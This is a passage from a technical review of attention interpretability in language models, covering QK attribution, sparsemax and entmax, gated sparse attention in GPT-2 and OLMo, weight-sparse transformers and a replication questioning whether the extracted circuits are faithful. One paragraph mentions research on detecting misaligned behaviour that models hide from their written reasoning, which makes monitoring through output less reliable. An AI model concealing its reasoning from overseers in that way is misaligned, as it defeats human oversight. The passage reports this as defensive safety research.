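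A second test used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and ask which box holds the jam. A head can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam". Finding it by place used two or three dimensions, and finding it by word used nine or ten. Swapping either set of dimensions moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. In one example, Lee and colleagues split each box's score into a part from the order, a part from the word and an unexplained remainder. The order and word parts each gave some score to a wrong box, which could easily be missed by looking only at the final attention weights.

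This method measures how much of a score a proposed explanation leaves out, which is an advantage over describing the pattern. But it can't find a feature that nobody has thought to look for, and it needs thousands of prompts that differ in the right way. QK attribution can suggest unexpected features, but only if an autoencoder has learned them.

### What the features leave out

Autoencoders reproduce a model's internal vectors imperfectly. QK attribution keeps the errors as separate terms, so its sums are exact, but part of the explanation may be hidden in those terms. In the question about World War II, for example, Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the "correct answer" feature arose at 1945, because much of the information from other tokens came through the error terms.

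Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate is rough and based on older autoencoders, but it indicates that a small reconstruction error can contain much of what a model has learned.

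It is also hard to turn lists of feature pairs into a general description of a head. Ranking the pairs by link strength alone, without activations, can give a wrong description of what the head does across texts, because superposition can make a model's weights strongly link features that are never active together. On any single prompt, such a link contributes nothing, since at least one of its features is inactive. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies these links in a one-layer transformer and calls them interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

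In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata doubts that researchers need learned features. He argues that most neurons in modern networks are understandable on their own and that earlier researchers misread the evidence against this. If he is right, researchers could multiply out attention scores using the outputs of neurons instead of features, since the algebra works for any sum. But he presents his claim about neurons as a working hypothesis, and his evidence is about neurons rather than attention.

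Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed QK attribution, has since given up complete explanation as its main goal. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted actions. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

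## Training models to attend to fewer tokens

An alternative to explaining a trained model's attention scores is to change the model so that its heads use fewer attention edges, in the hope that people can follow the ones that remain. Softmax makes this harder because it gives every visible token some weight.

### Functions that allow exact zeros

Martins and Astudillo proposed a replacement called sparsemax in 2016, and Peters and colleagues followed with 1.5-entmax in 2019, as *The Explanation Game* (2020) recounts. Among all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1, sparsemax picks the one closest to the attention scores. This amounts to subtracting the same threshold t from every score and replacing negative results with zero:

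a_j = max(s_j − t, 0)

Here t is the number that makes the weights sum to 1. The formula for 1.5-entmax is similar, but its results lie between those of softmax and sparsemax:

a_j = max(s_j/2 − t, 0)²

For the "milk" row of the earlier example, where the scores were 1, 2, 3 and 0, the functions give these weights:

| Function | The | cat | drank | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
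| 1.5-entmax | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax over the top 2 scores | 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |

*The Explanation Game* treats every word with a weight above zero as part of the explanation, so nobody has to choose a cut-off. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) gives another reason to prefer sparse weights. It studied models that first focus on part of the input and then classify it. When these models gave the right answer despite focusing on the wrong part, their attention was usually spread out.

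*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) found that sparse attention did little to make models easier to interpret. The researchers trained recurrent networks and transformers with sparse attention to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts. Whether attention was sparse or not, each word was only weakly related to the internal vector at its own position, so attending to only a few vectors did not mean that only a few words influenced the output. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), sparse attention also agreed less with other measures of importance than ordinary attention did.

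Top-k attention, the last row of the table, keeps only the k highest scores for each query. It is mainly used to make models faster, and Draye and colleagues explain three drawbacks for interpreting the patterns. Applying it to an already trained model hurts performance, a small k removes edges the model needs while a large k leaves too many to read, and every query gets the same number of edges.

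The first drawback is consistent with the finding that models usually work well with only the top 1% of their attention scores, because even 1% leaves far too many edges to read. A fixed k is a problem even when k is 1, because at every position a dormant head must still attend to something.

### A gate on every attention edge

Draye and colleagues instead adapted a method that Lei and colleagues had developed for SPARTAN, their model of moving objects. Each attention edge gets a gate A_ij, which is either open (1) or closed (0). The model draws it at random, with a probability that depends on the query and the key:

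probability that A_ij = 1: σ(q_i · k_j)

Output at position i: W_O Σ_j A_ij a_ij v_j

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the weights a_ij are the ordinary softmax weights. The model doesn't rescale them after closing a gate, so the weights that remain can sum to less than 1. If all the gates in a row are closed, the head writes nothing at that position.

The gate uses the same query and key as the softmax, but it depends on the actual values of the dot products, not only on the differences between them. In the "milk" row, the dot products before scaling were 2, 4, 6 and 0, which give gate probabilities of 0.88, 0.98, 0.998 and 0.50. Subtracting 8 from all four leaves the softmax weights unchanged but lowers the gate probabilities to 0.002, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.0003, so the head would usually attend to none of the tokens. Training can therefore switch a head off by lowering all of its dot products,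 or open a single edge by raising one of them.

A penalty on the softmax weights themselves would not achieve this. They always sum to 1, so a penalty on their total has no effect, and even a very small weight still lets information through. The number of open gates is a better target, but it changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The method therefore penalises the expected number of open gates in each layer l, which is the sum of their probabilities:

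E_l = Σ_i Σ_j σ(q_i · k_j)

For the "milk" row, the sum is 3.36 with the original dot products and 0.14 after the subtraction. The random draws cause the same difficulty for the prediction loss, so the researchers pass gradients through them using a standard smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick.

SPARTAN penalises paths instead of edges, because a token can influence another through a third. It counts the paths much as attention rollout does, by multiplying the layers' gate tables with the identity matrix added to each:

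paths = (A_L + I) … (A_2 + I)(A_1 + I)

If "was" reads from "Zambia" in the first layer and "great" reads from "was" in the second, these two open edges form three paths between different words, including one from "Zambia" to "great". Draye and colleagues penalize the expected number of open edges, summed over all layers. This discourages long chains only because it penalizes each edge in them, so a position in a later layer can still hold information from many words.

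### Pruning only while the loss stays near its target

A fixed penalty is hard to set. Lei and colleagues found that if it was too strong, the model closed every edge and stopped using the other objects altogether. They therefore turned the problem around. Instead of choosing how strongly to penalise edges, they chose how accurate the model had to remain:

minimise Σ_l E_l, subject to L ≤ L_target

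Here L is the prediction loss. In practice, training minimises

Σ_l E_l + λ(L − L_target)

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the loss is above the target, λ rises and accuracy matters more. While the loss is below the target, λ falls and closing edges matters more.

Suppose a change to the model would close ten edges and raise the loss by 0.005. With λ = 1,000, the change lowers the edge term of the training objective by 10 and raises the loss term by 5, so training pushes the model towards it. With λ = 4,000, the loss term rises by 20, so training pushes the model away from it. Edges keep closing until closing more would push the loss over the target. When the loss of one of Draye and colleagues' models jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close edges dropped automatically until the model recovered.

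The method works on a language model that has already been trained, because the gates need no new parameters and the original weights fit directly into the new architecture. Closing gates at random disturbs the model at first, but it recovers within a small number of steps. Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse model to match the original's predicted probabilities, which made training more stable.

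### Results on GPT-2 and OLMo

They applied the method to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, using one GPU for 7 and 14 days:

| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges left open | Length of training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 64 tokens |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 512 tokens |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. The abstract describes this as retaining the original loss, but the targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo. OLMo also kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks.

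If the percentages refer to edges that the causal mask allows, a head in sparse GPT-2 has about five open edges in a 64-token text, or one for every 14 tokens. No top-k rule could produce this, because it would keep at least one edge per token. A head in sparse OLMo has about 580 open edges in a 512-token text, slightly more than one per token. Across OLMo's 1,024 heads, that still leaves nearly 600,000 open edges, down from 134 million.

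Attention sinks mostly disappeared from sparse GPT-2. The first token still got attention in the first three layers but almost none from layer 5 onwards. As in models with gated attention, a head can have no effect on the output without attending to a sink.

The short texts are a serious limitation, because attention has much less room to spread over 64 tokens than over the thousands that language models now process. In one preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained a sparse and an ordinary version of Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its edges, or roughly 16 per token in each head. It found a planted fact 91.9% of the time, against 91.8% for the ordinary version, and a planted passkey 92.2% of the time, against 92.5%. But finding one planted fact was the RULER task that needed the fewest attention scores. Counting words needed by far the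 most, so it would be a harder test of sparse attention.

### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues tested whether fewer edges also mean simpler explanations by looking for the circuits behind particular answers. They patched each head individually and ranked the heads by their effect on the logit difference between right and wrong answers. Then they froze all but the highest-ranked heads and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the difference.

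In one test, GPT-2 had to finish copying a string of letters. The original model needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse model needed 9. The nine heads also had cleaner induction patterns, in which each token attended to a single earlier token at a fixed distance.

The other tasks included choosing the right name, as in the sentence about Mary and John, and completing "from the year 1363 to 13" with a later year. OLMo had to choose names in longer passages and fill in the documentation of a Python function. Across these tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges.

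Much of the reduction in circuit edges follows directly from the training. Sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open edges than the original, and sparse OLMo about 230 times fewer, so their circuits were almost certain to have fewer edges too. The reduction in heads is more informative because the penalty did not count heads, but it is much smaller.

### The opposite of "large"

The clearest example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which GPT-2 completes with "small". Draye and colleagues built attribution graphs for the sparse and original models by replacing the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers at once. In the sparse model's graph, most features fell into four groups: opposition, size, text in quotation marks and the answer "small".

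The size features at "large" connect directly to the answer. To find which attention heads carry this influence, the researchers froze one head at a time and measured how much of the connection disappeared. Five heads carried 80% of the connection in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original model. Each of the five used a single edge, from the last token back to "large".

With so few edges, the researchers could also examine why these heads attend to "large". The keys at "large" came mainly from the features for size and opposition, and the queries at the last token came mainly from features for quoted text. Information about "opposite" must therefore have reached the position of "large" in an earlier step. The five heads then read from that position, and their OV circuits turn the representation of "large" into one of "small".

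This account covers where the information comes from, what triggers the transfer and what arrives. But identifying the edges doesn't explain the most interesting step, which is how the OV circuits turn "large" into "small". The graph is also an approximation, because the researchers kept only 82 of its 459 features to make it readable.

Across ten such graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer edges and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of each connection between features. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours because the researchers could skip closed edges, which have no effect.

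### Making the weights sparse instead

Even when a model attends to fewer tokens, its queries, keys, values and MLPs remain dense, which also makes it hard to follow. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the weights sparse. They trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

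They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an optimiser searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node frozen at its average value. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of a query, key or value, or a single place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. At the same accuracy, the resulting circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections (nonzero weights, not attention edges between tokens) as circuits from dense models with a similar loss.

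The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. The first MLP produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One marks it as a quotation mark of either type. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

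Another circuit determines whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. One of its heads has a query of almost zero, so it attends equally to every token. Its value responds only to opening brackets, so the average value measures how deeply the list is nested. A second head then compares this average with a strong attention sink and responds only if the average is high enough.

A sparse pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a head. The first head's pattern is as diffuse as possible, yet the researchers could work out what the head does because so few weights are involved. In the Zambia example, the pattern was highly concentrated but still unreadable.

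The explanation also correctly predicted errors. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than one bracket among 10. As this implies, the model mistook long nested lists for flat ones. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Gao and colleagues found that dense models of similar ability had the same weakness with long lists, so dense models may use a similar method.

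The bracket-counting circuit was less clean, and the simplified account of it leaves out 11 attention nodes and 48 neurons that the researchers judged inessential. They studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

### Cost and scale

Sparser weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models reduce this trade-off because they can have more neurons for the same number of nonzero weights. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use, partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers and scattered zeros save them little work. Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most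 capable ones.

The short post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to train new models as a drawback, which the team accepts because it makes the circuits very clean. Sparse weights guarantee that most features have no connection, which removes the interference weights that complicate lists of feature pairs in dense models.

To apply the idea to existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal vectors into the other's at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less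 well. The experiments covered only two tasks in four-layer models, so they are early evidence that sparse models can help explain dense ones.

A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tested individual weights on the full range of training text. A language model wrote a short description of when each weight mattered, and the researchers tested it on new text. Between 17% and 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense ones. Sparse weights are easier to describe, but most still failed the test.

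### Are the small circuits faithful?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a 2026 replication, questions whether the circuits match what the models compute. Its author trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, though the advantage was smaller for recognising questions, where one of the three sparse models had none. The circuits also looked interpretable.

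The next experiment used a nonsensical task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No model would learn this from ordinary stories, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Predicting "she" or "he" took about 10 nodes. The search can evidently assemble a new mechanism from parts of the model by choosing what to remove. Wen and colleagues' proof that large random networks contain good approximations of smaller ones makes this less surprising.

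Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the models they came from:

| What the author compared | In the whole model | In the extracted circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A head's attention from the last token, pronoun task | Mostly on the name | Uniform |
| A node in the first layer | Active on male names | Active on female names, with the opposite sign |
| A node that seems to detect questions | Does not separate questions from statements | Separates them |
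| Choosing "him" or "her" when both people have the same gender | Right 81% of the time | Often almost always wrong |

The first row matters most for interpreting attention patterns. The circuit could work without attending to the name, because the search had kept only value nodes that respond to names. Someone studying the circuit would conclude that the head's attention pattern plays no part in the task, although the whole model uses it.

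The last row comes from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for the search, the two people always had different genders, so many circuits succeeded by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Of 100 searches with different random starting values, 77 found a sufficiently accurate circuit. These circuits behaved very differently from one another on sentences about two people of the same gender.

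The author set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. This difference limits what the author's findings imply about the original results. With averages, the pronoun circuit had about 100 nodes but may have been more faithful. The author concludes that the search method is flawed, but not that training with sparse weights is a mistake. It is not yet known whether the 16-fold difference would persist with a better search method.

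There seems to be no formal reply. In a comment under the post, someone who appears to be one of the original researchers calls the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp" but reports that setting nodes to zero usually gave larger circuits in their own experiments. Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, describes the same problem in that field and recommends letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, so that a circuit can't depend on a convenient combination of removals.

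Gao and colleagues showed that a circuit's nodes matter, because removing them from the whole model badly damages performance on the task. But they had already acknowledged in the original paper that the circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other texts instead of its average. A necessary node also may not play the same role in the circuit as in the whole model.

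Draye and colleagues' circuits are less prone to this problem because the team ranked whole heads instead of letting an optimiser choose among thousands of small parts. But for each model, they tried setting the frozen heads to zeros and to averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. They also didn't report a control with a nonsensical task, which would show how much of the difference between the sparse and original models depends on the search.

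### From the sparse model to the original

If a sparse model predicts text as well as a dense one, dense attention isn't necessary for reaching that loss. Draye and colleagues' results are strong evidence that it isn't necessary on short texts, apart from the small increase in loss they allowed. It doesn't follow that many attention patterns are redundant noise, as Barez and colleagues suggest they may be, because the original model may have used the edges that the sparse model learned to do without.

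Training changed much more than the gates. It could adjust every weight in GPT-2, and it also adjusted the MLPs in OLMo, so other components could take over work that the closed edges had done. Draye and colleagues compared the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 and found that 40% to 50% of the most important heads for a task were the same. They also compared each sparse head's open edges with the same number of top edges from the corresponding original head. Only 5% to 10% matched, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. The sparse model's circuit for "small" is therefore a hypothesis about how the original GPT-2 finds the answer, and testing it would require interventions on the original.

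Draye and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they aimed to reorganise the model rather than preserve its circuits. If a developer used the sparse model in place of the original, only the sparse model's circuits would matter. It is unknown whether this is practical for large models and long texts. It is also unknown whether penalising edges from the start of training would give simpler circuits than adding the penalty afterwards, since only small models, such as SPARTAN and the addition model, have been trained with the penalty from the start.

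A model with fewer edges may also still be hard to understand. Each remaining edge may carry more information than before, and the 600,000 open edges in sparse OLMo are too many to inspect. Barez and colleagues list interpretable attention patterns as the benefit of this kind of training, but the main evidence is a count of heads and edges, plus selected examples. Nobody has tested whether people who see the sparse patterns can predict the model's behaviour better than people who see the dense ones. Gao and colleagues came closer when they used the bracket circuit to predict errors that the whole model then made.
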